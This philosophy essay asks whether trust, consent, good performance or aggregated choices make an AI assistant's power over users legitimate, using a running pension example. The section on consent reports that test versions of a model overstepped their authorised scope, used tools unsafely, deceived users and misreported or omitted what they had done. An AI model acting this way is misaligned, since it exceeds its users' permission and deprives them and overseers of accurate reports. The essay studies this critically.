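The last word also protects people only if they have some idea when to use it. The customers of Baier's dishonest plumber are free to call someone else, but they stay because his bad work looks like an honest attempt. As Ana checks the assistant's work less, she keeps the right to overrule it but has fewer occasions to do so. One user's freedom to leave also does little to limit the company's power over the other users, unless many leave together.

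Freely given trust may bring a system more power of some kinds than forced reliance does. A provider that makes everyone go through its assistant makes them dependent on it, but suspicious users will tell it as little as possible and keep their own records. People who chose the assistant because they trust it are more likely to give it their passwords and leave matters to its judgement. This is a conjecture about typical users, and it has exceptions. In the original version C, Ana did not choose the assistant but trusts it because she finds the test results convincing. Her trust gives the assistant its discretion, and whether she chose it mainly affects how easily she can leave.

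A person who trusts a system initially gives it the same amount of discretion whether the trust is earned or manufactured. If the system later becomes less trustworthy, earned trust falls, and so does the power that rests on it, but manufactured trust would leave that power in place.

### Can a system without goals hold power?

Another objection is that power is the ability to get what one wants, so trust can't make an assistant powerful if it wants nothing. Falcone and Castelfranchi's own theory seems to support this, since they hold that an agent has power only in relation to some goal. It is also odd to call trust a system's capital if the system has nothing to use it for.

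Their theory covers artificial agents, and they define a goal as a state of the world that the agent wishes to obtain. Whether an assistant wishes for anything is disputable. It behaves as if it had a goal when it works through the steps of moving a pension and tries another route after one fails. But Ana set that goal, and a defender of the objection can say that the assistant merely serves it.

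Even if the defender is right, a company that can rewrite the assistant's instructions can use users' trust in the assistant for the company's own goals, so the objection only settles who holds the power. The objection is even weaker against discretionary power, meaning the ability to make decisions that affect other people's interests. The assistant has this power when Ana asks it to look after her pension, because it has to choose one fund out of hundreds and its choice affects her income whether or not it wants anything.

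The case is harder when neither the company nor anyone else intends the effect. An undetected quirk of training might lead the assistant to recommend risky funds slightly too often, and millions of people might retire with less as a result. Nobody would be using power to pursue a goal, but the decisions would still be the assistant's, and users' trust would still have magnified their effect, as it magnified the harm from bad recommendations in the invented example. Someone who reserves the word "power" for intended effects can call this a risk instead, but would still have to examine it for the same reasons.

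### Persuasion without trust

An AI system could also persuade people who do not trust it. A juror may expect a barrister to say whatever helps her client and still find her argument convincing.

A system that persuades people has to give them something to respond to, such as an argument, a story or an appeal to their sympathy. They can examine the argument, check the facts or ask someone else for the opposing case, although a skilled persuader may make them less inclined to do so. But if Ana trusts her assistant, it can simply tell her which fund to choose, and if she has delegated the choice, it can choose without telling her anything.

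A system can also use persuasion to gain trust. An assistant could talk Ana into trusting it with her account, and it would then no longer have to persuade her of each transaction. If it could only persuade her, she could end its influence by closing the conversation, but with access to her account it could keep moving her money afterward.

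## Whether choosing to use a system counts as consent to its power

A company that runs an assistant could admit that its users' trust gives it power over them and still see nothing wrong, because they agreed to it. Consent does justify power in many ordinary cases, such as when a patient agrees to surgery or a homeowner hires a removal firm to empty the house. Whether starting to use an assistant counts as this kind of consent depends on what consent is and what can invalidate it.

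### What consent does

Consent is an act by which one person changes what another may do. If Ana tells a neighbour he can borrow her car, he gains permission to take it. Without that permission, he would wrong her by taking the car, even if he returned it undamaged. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, explain how such acts could make power legitimate. People should be free to direct their own lives, and another party's power over them threatens that freedom. But if they give up part of their freedom because they judge that this serves their interests, the power they grant becomes an extension of their freedom. The argument comes from debates about the state, and Stone and Mittelstadt apply it to automated systems that make or help make decisions about people in areas such as university admissions, hiring and detention before trial.

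A person can say yes without giving valid consent. Stone and Mittelstadt require consent to be informed, meaning she knows enough about the proposal to reach a considered decision, and voluntary, meaning she has reasonable alternatives. Medicine and law suggest three more conditions. She must be competent to understand and weigh the decision, unlike a small child or a heavily sedated patient. The other party may do only what she consented to. And if her consent gives someone continuing power over her, she must be able to withdraw it, since otherwise a single choice would bind her however badly things went. One-off permissions don't need this last condition, because nobody can withdraw consent to an operation that is over.

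### Trust without consent, and consent without trust

Trust is an attitude, and it does not change what anyone is allowed to do. Even if Ana trusts her neighbour completely, he may not take her car unless she has said he can.

Trust also doesn't require any act, whereas entrusting, as Baier describes it, is intentional and usually formal. People may trust without knowing it, and they may trust someone who doesn't know about it or doesn't want it. Such trust can't be consent, because a person can't give permission without knowing she is giving it. Ana probably didn't notice that she had gradually stopped checking the assistant's work, and she certainly didn't give anyone permission for anything by doing so.

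Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it, and that the trusted party should have had some chance to accept or refuse it. Someone could apply the first test to Ana by telling her how little she now checks and asking whether she wants to go on like this. If she says yes, she has consented from then on, but not for the previous year. Baier makes a similar point about families. Grown children and their parents may explicitly agree on what they owe each other, but this cannot turn the child's early trust into one side of a bargain.

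People consent without trust just as often. A patient who distrusts the only surgeon on duty may still sign the form allowing the operation. A tenant may sign a lease with a landlord he suspects will find an excuse to keep the deposit.

Trust and consent can go together. In consent-based trust, people choose what to hand over to a system and on what terms, and they do so because they have confidence in it. Their choice is informed, voluntary, limited in scope and open to withdrawal.

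The argument that users have authorised an assistant's power can now be stated more exactly:

1. Users adopt the assistant voluntarily.
2. By adopting it, they express consent to the power it gains over them.
3. Valid consent makes power legitimate.
4. Therefore the assistant's power over its users is legitimate.

The argument moves from consent in the second premise to valid consent in the third. The conclusion therefore follows only if adopting an assistant meets every condition for valid consent, and voluntariness is just one of them.

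### Is adoption voluntary?

People choose to install assistants on their phones, so the first premise is true of many users. But people also have to deal with AI systems they did not choose, and Stone and Mittelstadt describe three ways they can lack a practical alternative. There may be only one provider, as when a court uses a risk assessment tool and the defendant cannot take his case elsewhere. Every provider in a sector may use such systems, so switching makes no difference. Or an alternative may exist but be impractical, such as a public school that admits pupils without an algorithm but is too far from the family's home. People who are poor or socially marginalised have fewer practical alternatives, so if legitimacy rests on consent, they are more likely than others to live under illegitimate systems.

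Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems. A listener who dislikes having a program pick songs can do without it, which is a reasonable alternative. But nobody can reasonably expect a person to give up medical treatment or schooling to avoid an algorithm.

This conclusion is too sweeping for some assistants. In version A, the stakes are too high for Ana to ignore her pension, but she can take her question to another assistant or a human adviser. High stakes undermine consent only when such alternatives are missing too, which could happen to Ana if human advisers retired or began to repeat the output of the same few models. Stone and Mittelstadt write mainly about institutions that use software to make decisions about people, and those people usually have much less choice than someone who asks an assistant for advice.

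It may also be wrong to require reasonable alternatives for consent at all. A patient who will die without an operation has none, yet her consent permits the surgeon to operate. One explanation is that the surgeon did not cause her predicament. By contrast, a pension provider that dismisses its staff, and then points out that its customers have all agreed to use the assistant, has removed the alternatives itself. The surgeon's permission is also narrow, and professional duties govern how he uses it. A lack of alternatives probably undermines consent most when the party seeking permission caused that lack and the permission is broad.

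### Does using a system express consent?

Many users have never said they accept an assistant's power over them, so if they have consented, they must have done so through their actions. Political philosophers faced the same problem with governments long ago.

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only a person's own consent can make him subject to a government. Since few people consent expressly, he held that they can also do so tacitly. On his view, anyone who owns land in a government's territory, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways consents to obey its laws for as long as he does so. He is free to give up what he owns there and leave. A company could similarly argue that people who use its AI assistant accept the arrangement by enjoying its benefits, and can end it by closing their accounts. The argument is more plausible for an assistant than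 for a government, because leaving an assistant is usually far easier than leaving a country.

David Hume replied to arguments like Locke's in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He thought a person can consent by implication only if he believes the matter depends on his choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about staying in his country. Hume wrote that we might as well claim a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

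The sleeping man can't get off the ship, and he never decided to board it. People who use AI systems may face only one of these problems. If an overnight update adds an assistant to someone's email program, she can perhaps switch it off, but she never decided to have it. Someone else may have chosen her assistant carefully and find years later that she can't manage without it.

Even a deliberate decision to use something may show only that a person wants its benefits. Suppose a host asks whether anybody minds an open window, and nobody answers. The guests' silence counts as consent because they heard the question, knew the host would take silence for a yes, and could easily have objected. When Ana asked an assistant about her pension, nobody asked whether she would also let it set the standard by which she judges risk, so her use of it can't be taken as a yes.

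The company may say that it asked for consent, since users accept its terms of service before they begin. Hardly anyone reads these terms, but that alone does not make the acceptance worthless. People who hire a car without reading the contract still know roughly what they are agreeing to. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that customers who sign a standard form agree specifically to the few terms they have discussed and the general type of transaction, and give blanket assent to any other terms that are not unreasonable.

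Llewellyn's proposal works well for a subscription price or a rule against sharing passwords, but it is much harder to apply to the power that grows out of trust. When Ana signed up, neither she nor the company knew that she would stop checking the assistant's work or ask it when to retire. Many services also reserve the right to change what they offer, and a user who accepts such a clause agrees to changes that nobody has decided on yet. She also doesn't negotiate the terms. Baier remarks that contracts belong to a society of near equals, and one customer among a million is hardly the company's equal.

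Reading the terms carefully would not necessarily make her consent informed either. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that automated systems are usually proprietary and that the people affected often cannot tell when or how an institution uses them, and people cannot consent to something they don't know about. The models are also technically opaque, because they may combine millions of interdependent features, and explanations of them tend to be simplified or to cover only single outputs. Informed consent may also require knowing what data is behind a model, how the institution uses it in its procedures, and what results a person like her can expect. Stone and Mittelstadt think that better disclosure could solve part of the problem. They are less hopeful about technical opacity, because some of the public will always be unable or unwilling to understand the systems well enough.

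Patients can give valid consent to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it acts on the brain, but they do need to know the main risks. Similarly, Ana has little need to know how the model works in order to consent to using it, but she does need to know how often its pension advice is wrong, who can change that advice, whether anyone pays for its recommendations and who will compensate her if it fails. A company could disclose most of this in a page. The error rate is the hardest to provide, because an anaesthetist can cite outcomes for earlier patients given the same drug, whereas a developer may have replaced last month's model with one that has no record yet.

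### How far the permission reaches

Permission to do one thing does not extend to everything that serves the same end. In Baier's example, a babysitter has permission to look after a child, but this does not cover painting the nursery, however good the result. Baier also imagines going into dark library stacks after judging that the few people there are harmless. One of them seizes her from behind, frightening but not hurting her, and explains that she did it to teach Baier to be more careful. Baier had trusted these strangers with her peace and safety at that moment, but not with her long-term safety.

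The parents had presumably never told the babysitter not to paint. Baier thinks that normal people pick up cues about the limits of what others have left to them. A friend who hears about someone's troubles knows to listen, keep them private, and ask before trying to remove their cause. So a permission can be vague and still have limits. An AI agent that Ana has told to sort out her pension also has to infer the limits of her permission.

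According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests revealed problems with "scope authorization". The model, intended to handle complex tasks with less human help, went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use external tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and at times did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done.

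These faults affect different conditions of consent. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is acting without permission, however useful the result. An agent that misreports its work may have stayed within its instructions, but the user no longer has the information she needs to decide whether to withdraw her consent.

Keeping an agent within its scope can make it less helpful, as with a babysitter who phones the parents before opening a window. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

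OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model's respect for limits as one reason users can trust its judgement more and leave tasks to it. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised targets in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI ran the test itself, without the safeguards of its released products, so the figures don't show how often either model oversteps in daily use. OpenAI later reported that the next version was worse at staying within its authorised scope. A user who had started delegating tasks because of Astra's result would have had no reason to expect this from an update.

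OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so this did not happen to the public. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes safety documentation showing that the new model more often leaves out the obstacles it met when it reports on its work. OpenAI said it was investigating why. A user would want to know this before extending a permission from the old model to the new one, but few users read such documents.

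The third premise, that valid consent makes power legitimate, also holds only within the scope of the consent. Even Locke thought consent could not grant every power, since he denied that a person could make himself a slave by consenting to it. And Ana can consent only for herself. Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a relation between those who hold a power and those subject to it, and each such relation needs its own justification. Ana's consent therefore does not justify the assistant's power over fund managers who need its recommendation, or over friends whose letters it can read once it has access to her mail.

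### Competition, easy exit and repeated consent

A defender of the argument from adoption can accept most of these criticisms and reply that companies could meet them without giving up on consent, for example through competition. If several companies offer assistants, users have alternatives, and a company that overreaches will lose customers to one that doesn't.

This helps as long as the products differ in what matters and users can see the difference. Users can easily compare prices and speed, but it is much harder to compare how freely each company may alter its assistant's advice. If every company reserves the right to replace its model whenever it likes, users cannot refuse that power by choosing among them.

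Easy exit supports Locke's argument more directly. If Ana can take her records and leave at any time, her decision to stay is some evidence that she accepts the arrangement. That evidence weakens over the years if she comes to depend on the assistant. Even if her first choice was valid, her continued use may no longer express a choice. A company that wanted to rely on exit would have to keep it easy, for instance by giving Ana her records in a form another adviser could use.

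Repeated consent is the most promising reply. An assistant could ask permission to read a user's pension statements and ask separately before moving any money. It could ask again when the developer replaces the model or the provider changes its instructions. Permissions could lapse after six months unless the user renewed them, so that access she had forgotten about would end. This fits Stone and Mittelstadt's view that a new relation of power, which needs its own justification, begins whenever the parties or the kind of power change.

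Repeated requests for consent, however, use up the user's attention. Suppose moving a pension takes forty steps and the assistant asks before each one. Ana will probably read the first few requests and approve the rest by reflex, including the one that commits her to a penalty if she leaves the new fund within five years. If the assistant asked only before costly or irreversible steps, it might interrupt her three times, and she might read all three. But somebody has to decide which steps are important enough, and if the company does, it has discretion over when to seek her consent as well as over her pension. She could at least set the threshold herself, perhaps as a sum of money.

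Better consent requests tell a user more and narrow what she permits, but they don't help someone who has to agree to get the service at all.

### Ana's consent in versions A and C

Hume allowed that there is such a thing as tacit consent. His clearest example was a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and its laws. Ana in version A is in much the same position, since she is competent, informed by the tests and free to leave. (In version B, where the assistant flatters her, manipulation may have spoiled her consent even though she had the same alternatives.)

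Her consent in version A is valid but covers little. She asked for a recommendation and moved the money herself. If the company later wants the assistant to move money for her, it needs further permission, however much her trust has grown. From the tests, she learned about the quality of the advice but not about the company's interests. If the company takes a commission on the recommended fund, and she would have gone elsewhere had she known, it can't claim that she agreed to advice influenced by that commission.

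In version C she is just as competent and well informed, but nobody gave her a choice. She joined the provider when it still had staff. The provider might point to a clause in her contract that lets it change how it serves customers, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that powers which are already legitimate need no further justification. This would be a fair answer if the assistant only carried out her instructions, as a clerk used to do. But it also recommends what to do with her savings, and a developer she has never dealt with may have shaped those recommendations and so gained a power over her that her old contract did not mention.

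The provider also can't claim that Ana tacitly consents to the assistant by leaving her savings where they are, because she can move them only through the assistant.

The tests have convinced Ana, so she might say she would have chosen this assistant anyway. That gives her less to complain about, but it is not consent. A neighbour who takes her car without asking does not have her permission just because she would have lent it to him. The provider could still ask for her actual consent, but it would first have to keep some staff for customers who prefer them, or let people transfer their savings free of charge by another route. Customers who then chose the assistant would have agreed to use it.

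## Whether acceptance, good performance or many separate choices make power legitimate

Users' consent justifies only part of the power that an assistant gains from their trust, and none of its power over anyone else. To defend the rest, a company might argue that the public accepts its position, that its assistant makes better decisions than users do, or that it gained its position through millions of separate choices, none of which wronged anybody.

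### Public acceptance

Fear and self-interest explain some obedience, but the German sociologist Max Weber thought a political order is more stable when people believe it has a right to rule. He called an order legitimate when people hold this belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists his three sources of the belief: the order has existed for a long time, people have faith in its leader, or they trust its legality. An AI assistant could win acceptance in similar ways, as people get used to it, come to like its personality, or hear that a regulator has approved it.

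Weber's notion of legitimacy helps predict whether a power will last, but it can't be used to judge whether anyone should hold that power, because the people who accept it may be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which had good reputations until their misconduct became public. If acceptance were enough to make power legitimate, Enron would have been entitled to its position until reporters exposed it, and their reporting would have ended that entitlement instead of showing that it never existed.

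Weber's definition also can't be what people mean when they call a power legitimate. People who think a government is legitimate usually have a reason, such as that it won a fair election. If legitimacy were only people's belief in it, that belief wouldn't be about anything.

Acceptance is especially weak evidence that an AI system's power is legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt point to what they call embeddedness: the more an institution becomes part of daily life, the less willing people are to reconsider whether it should have its power, and the more readily they overlook its bad conduct. Automated systems also seem objective, which makes their decisions look permissible. Just as Ana stopped checking her assistant's figures, she may stop asking whether it should have access to her account, even though she never decided that it should.

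In other cases people comply with a power because they can't do anything else. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where most people spend most of their time and whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Nobody steals or insults anyone, because the software makes it impossible. An observer would see perfect compliance but couldn't infer from it what the inhabitants think of the designers. Lazar argues that people who could resist a power and choose not to have endorsed it at least minimally, so a power that makes resistance impossible also removes this evidence of endorsement. The provider in version C lacks the same evidence when it reports that all its customers use the assistant.

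The political theorist David Beetham proposed a standard between Weber's and a purely moral one. Under it, power is legitimate if it meets people's own beliefs about what justifies power, whether or not they currently approve of it. Most savers presumably believe that a financial adviser should tell them about any commission it receives. If Ana's assistant conceals a commission, its power is illegitimate by its users' own standards, even if a survey finds that nine in ten are content. A company could usefully apply this test without settling any deep question in moral philosophy, but it works only if people's standards are independent of the power they are judging. Ana now asks the assistant how much risk someone like her should take. She might also ask it how much an adviser should disclose, and its answer could shape the standard by which she judges it.

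Acceptance still has some moral importance. Power that people accept takes less surveillance and force to maintain, and a company that fears losing acceptance may behave better. Stone and Mittelstadt cite the campaigns against sweatshop labour at Nike and Apple as examples of this pressure. The pressure gives a company a reason to deserve acceptance only if the public can find out when the company doesn't deserve it.

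### Good performance

A company might care more about results than about what people believe. If its assistant chooses pensions better than its users do, they are better off when the assistant decides, and asking what right it has to decide may seem perverse.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential theory that connects authority to results. When a teacher sets homework, she expects her instruction to replace her pupils' own weighing of whether to do it, rather than add one more consideration. Raz calls an instruction that works this way a pre-emptive reason. His normal justification thesis, from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is that the normal way to show that one party has authority over a person is to show that she would probably act better on the reasons that already apply to her by treating that party's directives as binding than by working out those reasons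 for herself. Raz calls this the service conception, because a legitimate authority serves the people it directs.

Suppose Ana would choose a suitable fund 60 per cent of the time, and the assistant 90 per cent of the time. If she follows its recommendations only when she agrees with them, she always ends up with her own choice and is still right 60 per cent of the time. She gets the full benefit only if she follows the assistant even when it seems wrong to her. She might do even better by overruling it only when she is very sure, if she can tell when she knows more than it does. Raz's theory therefore explains why it can be rational to set one's own judgement aside, and it fits delegation to a good AI system well.

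It is less clear that such a system would have any right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt ask the reader to imagine a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You have an excellent record as an investor, you care about her, and you would manage her money carefully and fairly. You still have no right to take over her money, even though she would be richer if you did.

A follower of Raz can explain this, because Raz requires that acting on the right reasons be more important than deciding for oneself, and that may not be true of a person's spending. The philosopher Stephen Darwall devised a case to get around this answer, which McBride describes along with Raz's reply in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (2011). In the case, Darwall has good reason to save for retirement and would do best to follow a financial expert's instructions. He stipulates that the value of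 making his own choices does not outweigh this. Even so, the expert has no standing to give him orders, and ignoring her would be foolish but not disobedient. Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) that the benefits of following someone are the wrong kind of reason for thinking that she has authority.

Raz agrees that the expert has no authority to direct Darwall, but he denies that the case meets his own condition. Once the expert has named the best fund and Darwall believes her, he knows which fund is best as well as she does. He can act on that knowledge, so an order would add nothing. Raz contrasts this with rules that solve coordination problems. Before anyone tells drivers which side of the road to use, there is no right answer for them to learn, so the instruction itself gives them a new reason.

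Raz's reply works as long as Ana's assistant only advises her. After it has recommended a fund, she knows what it recommends and can decide what to do. But if it manages her pension under a standing instruction and makes hundreds of small adjustments without reporting them, it keeps its advantage in knowledge, and Raz's condition seems to be met after all. Darwall's complaint then applies again. If Ana stops the assistant halfway through an adjustment, she may lose money, but she does not wrong it or the company, because the account is hers however skilled the assistant is.

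Raz also requires that the person subject to an authority be able to know that it meets the condition. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani interprets this as being able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, and criticises the requirement. Whatever its defects, it distinguishes version A from version B. The flattering assistant in version B may give advice as good as its rival's, but Ana's only evidence is its compliments and confident tone. She could look up test results if they exist, but if nobody has tested the assistant, on Raz's account it has no authority over her, however good it is.

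Raz therefore does not hold that good performance is enough. According to McBride, he holds that meeting the normal justification thesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for authority. A company that cites its assistant's accuracy as a complete defence of its power would be claiming more than Raz does.

### Who decides, how and for what

Lazar separates three questions about power: what a party uses it for, how the party uses it, and who the party is. Justifying power by performance conflates these questions, since good results settle only the first. The second is about procedure, such as whether the party treats like cases alike, explains its decisions and lets people challenge them. The third is whether this party, rather than another, has the right to decide.

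During the Covid-19 pandemic, smartphone apps were meant to identify people who had been near an infected person. They would probably have been most effective alongside human contact tracers, but this could have created a central database of everyone's close contacts. To work properly on iPhones and Android phones, the apps needed a protocol designed by Apple and Google. The two companies chose a decentralised version that protected privacy but could not support the human tracers. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but argues that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries.

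Good procedures don't establish who should hold power either. Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post, and Lazar thinks the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But the board has its position only because Facebook created it, so in his view it lacks the authority to govern the people whose speech it judges. He makes a similar criticism of companies that train language models to respect human values. At best, this training improves what the models do, but it doesn't show why these companies should be the ones to choose the values.

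Lazar argues that good and fair decisions alone do not meet the objections from freedom, equality and collective self-determination. A benevolent ruler whom nobody can remove may never mistreat his subjects, but they are safe only as long as he stays benevolent, and they are not his equals. On this view, it matters who appointed the pension assistant in version C, even if it saves Ana from a ruinous investment and she doesn't care who appointed it.

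The question is also easier to answer when the power covers only a person's own affairs. Lazar accepts that a person may decide more or less as she likes within a domain that is properly hers. Ana's pension is hers in this sense, so she can give the assistant the right to manage it by appointing the assistant. The skilled investor in Stone and Mittelstadt's example lacks only his friend's permission. Good performance gives people a reason to appoint an adviser, but it doesn't give the adviser the right to act without being appointed.

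Some uses of power can be right even when the question of who decides has not been answered. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, an illegitimate regime that was still right to enforce its law against murder. Similarly, the assistant in version C acts rightly if it blocks a fraudster trying to empty Ana's account, but that is a poor reason to leave the provider's arrangement as it is.

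### Many separate choices

A company could answer the question of who decides by pointing to its users. Each user put it in charge of a small part of their own affairs, as Ana did, and its power is the total of what they gave it. If each grant of power was legitimate, the total should be too.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic argument of this kind, about wealth, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He tells readers to start from whatever distribution of money they consider just, perhaps equal shares. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him twenty-five cents from the price of each ticket to a home game. A million people happily pay this over the season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Everyone was entitled to the money they started with, and those who gave some of it to Chamberlain chose to do so. Nozick asks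 how the new distribution could be unjust.

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977) that one reason to limit how much a person may own is to stop him acquiring too much power over others. The fans may have thought only about the game, and not about living in a society where one man has that much more money than they do. Nozick had written that people who never bought a ticket still have the shares they had before. Cohen answers that a share's worth depends on what other people have, because someone with an ordinary income can do less with it if a few rich people can outbid him. People who took no part in the exchanges, including those not yet born, therefore have an interest in them that nobody considered.

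Nozick anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote, he considers that a transfer might change a third party's options, and asks what we should say if the fans had produced the same effect by spending their own money separately. Cohen replies that a million fans acting independently are much less likely than Chamberlain to buy up houses and leave them empty in the hope of a higher price. He adds that if they did produce the same result, anyone who worried about Chamberlain doing it would worry about that too.

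Nozick's fuller answer is that other people's choices always limit one's own, and that this is no ground for complaint if they had a right to make those choices. He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry, with each sex agreeing on how to rank the other. The most desired pair marry, then the next, until the last man and the last woman have only each other. Both would have preferred somebody else, but nobody has wronged them, so Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily. Cohen objected that, on this account, nobody forces a justly convicted prisoner to stay in jail.

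Nozick is right that people who lose an option have not always been wronged. Suppose a financial adviser has a hundred clients and needs sixty to stay in business. Forty-one switch to an AI assistant, and she closes. The other fifty-nine lose an adviser they liked. But they had no right to make the forty-one stay, just as a struggling bakery's regular customers have no right to make their neighbours shop there.

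But Nozick's example leaves out power. When the other couples marry, none of them gains any control over the last man and woman. If the fifty-nine clients find that every adviser in town has closed and that their pension providers now deal with customers only through the assistant, they have lost an option and also come under the power of a company to which they granted none. The forty-one who switched were entitled to take their own business elsewhere, but they had no authority over the others to give the company. In the same way, a million people can each lend a neighbour their own car, but even together they can't give him permission to take somebody else's.

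The fund managers who need the assistant's recommendation are in a similar position. If the assistant has a million users with savings of 50,000 euros each, and a change to its instructions moves 1 per cent of those savings from one fund to another, each user moves 500 euros and may hardly notice, but the second fund receives 500 million. Lazar (2022) describes this aggregate power in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. Each user's permission covered only her own 500 euros, and none of them could authorise anyone to decide which funds survive.

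Nozick's own theory also limits what people may acquire through fair exchanges. He adapts a condition from Locke, under which nobody may appropriate something if this leaves others worse off than they would have been without the appropriation. It rules out taking all the drinkable water in the world, and Nozick adds that it equally rules out buying it all. He could say that the purchase which completes the monopoly is not a legitimate step, so that his general principle survives. But that purchase may look exactly like the ones before it. Whether it is legitimate depends on what the buyer already owns, so inspecting each transaction by itself is not enough. (Nozick did not expect free markets to violate the condition in practice.)

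### *Gradual Disempowerment* and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry about accumulated choices to society as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create things and pass them on. This need gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases, because they can strike, leave or refuse to cooperate. If AI systems can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions that use them will outcompete those that don't. Each replacement may be sensible, and nobody has to seize power. But as people become less necessary, institutions have less reason to serve them, and people might eventually lose their influence permanently.

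In Emerson's terms, the stronger party stops depending on the weaker one. If the company behind Ana's assistant came to earn most of its money from trade with other automated firms, even a boycott by all its million customers would do it little harm. Political scientists have made a similar argument about states that are funded by oil and so need little tax from their citizens.

Critics of the paper reply that people would still own things and vote, and would have capable assistants working for them. Faithful assistants could warn users who were losing influence and help them keep it. Institutions already support many people they do not need as workers, such as pensioners, who do well in most rich democracies largely because they vote. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades,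 as electricity did, and that more and more of people's work will be supervising and controlling it. If they are right, societies would have time to notice the problem and respond.

The reply about faithful assistants is only partly reassuring. If a cheaper, fully automated pension provider served Ana best, a faithful assistant would tell her to switch, and it would tell a million other savers the same. The advice would be good for each of them, but by following it they would together put the last human advisers out of business. Such assistants could also help their users organise, but someone would have to want that first. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, the state and culture influence one another, so people who have lost influence over one can't count on using another to regain it. Pensioners' votes protect them as long as governments respond to votes, and the paper predicts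 that this may change.

We can only forecast how likely this process is, and the paper contains no measurement that could settle it. But the process only has to be possible to matter for legitimacy. People could each make choices they were entitled to make and still end up with an arrangement that nobody chose and that they could no longer change. Their earlier choices would not then justify the power they lived under, because one purpose of having a choice is to be able to change it later.

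### Reasons that everyone could accept

If individual permissions can't legitimize power over third parties, perhaps a justification that all those parties could accept would. The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that a state's power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational people, can endorse. He thought officials should defend those essentials with "public reasons", which don't depend on any one religion or philosophy of life. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss Reuben Binns's proposal to extend this idea to algorithms, in which public reasons would provide common ground when the people who run a system disagree with the people it affects.

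This works well for some practices. Hardly anyone could reasonably object to a rule that an assistant must not lie about its commissions, and a company that broke the rule could not justify doing so with a reason its customers would share.

Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reasons could settle most of the choices developers make. Rawls meant them for fundamental questions, such as basic rights, on which wide agreement is possible, but developers have to make far more detailed decisions. For example, a court's risk-assessment tool can be strict, so that some people who would not have reoffended stay in jail, or lenient, so that some who go free commit further crimes. Reasonable people disagree about the right balance because they disagree about how much harm prison does and how much risk a community should bear. A pension assistant raises similar but milder questions. One saver wants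 to leave as much as possible to her children, another wants to travel while he is fit, and a third belongs to a religion that forbids earning interest. All three are being reasonable, but no default setting suits them all.

A looser version of the theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Gerald Gaus and others, requires only that reasonable people support the same decision, even if for different reasons. For example, an atheist and a believer might both support letting savers exclude certain funds. This version helps when everyone can accept the same policy, which is often possible if the system can offer people a choice, but it can't help with the court's tool, which has to set a cutoff somewhere.

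Stone and Mittelstadt allow for exceptions. Following Iason Gabriel, they accept that some systems influence major institutions so much that they belong to the basic structure of society, where public reasons are more useful. An assistant that most citizens used to deal with their government might be one such system. Public reasons may also be enough in a small group whose members share many beliefs, such as a profession.

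A. John Simmons, who argues that only actual consent can make a state legitimate, has a more basic objection. If people could reasonably endorse an institution, that may show it is a good one to have, but in his view it does not give any particular institution the right to direct them. Rawls's defenders answer that the problem of legitimacy is how citizens may use force over one another at all, and that this depends on having an acceptable justification. Even if they are right about states, a private company has to explain why it should be the one to impose a solution that people could accept.

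### Democratic authorisation

Democracy offers a way to settle who decides without requiring everyone to agree. Stone and Mittelstadt reason that living with others always restricts people, because their interests conflict and somebody has to settle the conflicts. The restriction is objectionable when some people decide for others who have less say. If everyone, including the outvoted minority, has equal influence over a decision, nobody is subject to anyone else in this way.

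This would also cover people whom consent leaves out. The fund managers and the fifty-nine clients who lost their adviser never agreed to anything with the company, but as citizens they have a say in what the law allows it to do. For the same reason, a law could make something like version C legitimate. If a legislature decided after open debate that pension providers may serve customers through an assistant, Ana could be subject to that arrangement without having chosen it, much as she is subject to a speed limit she voted against.

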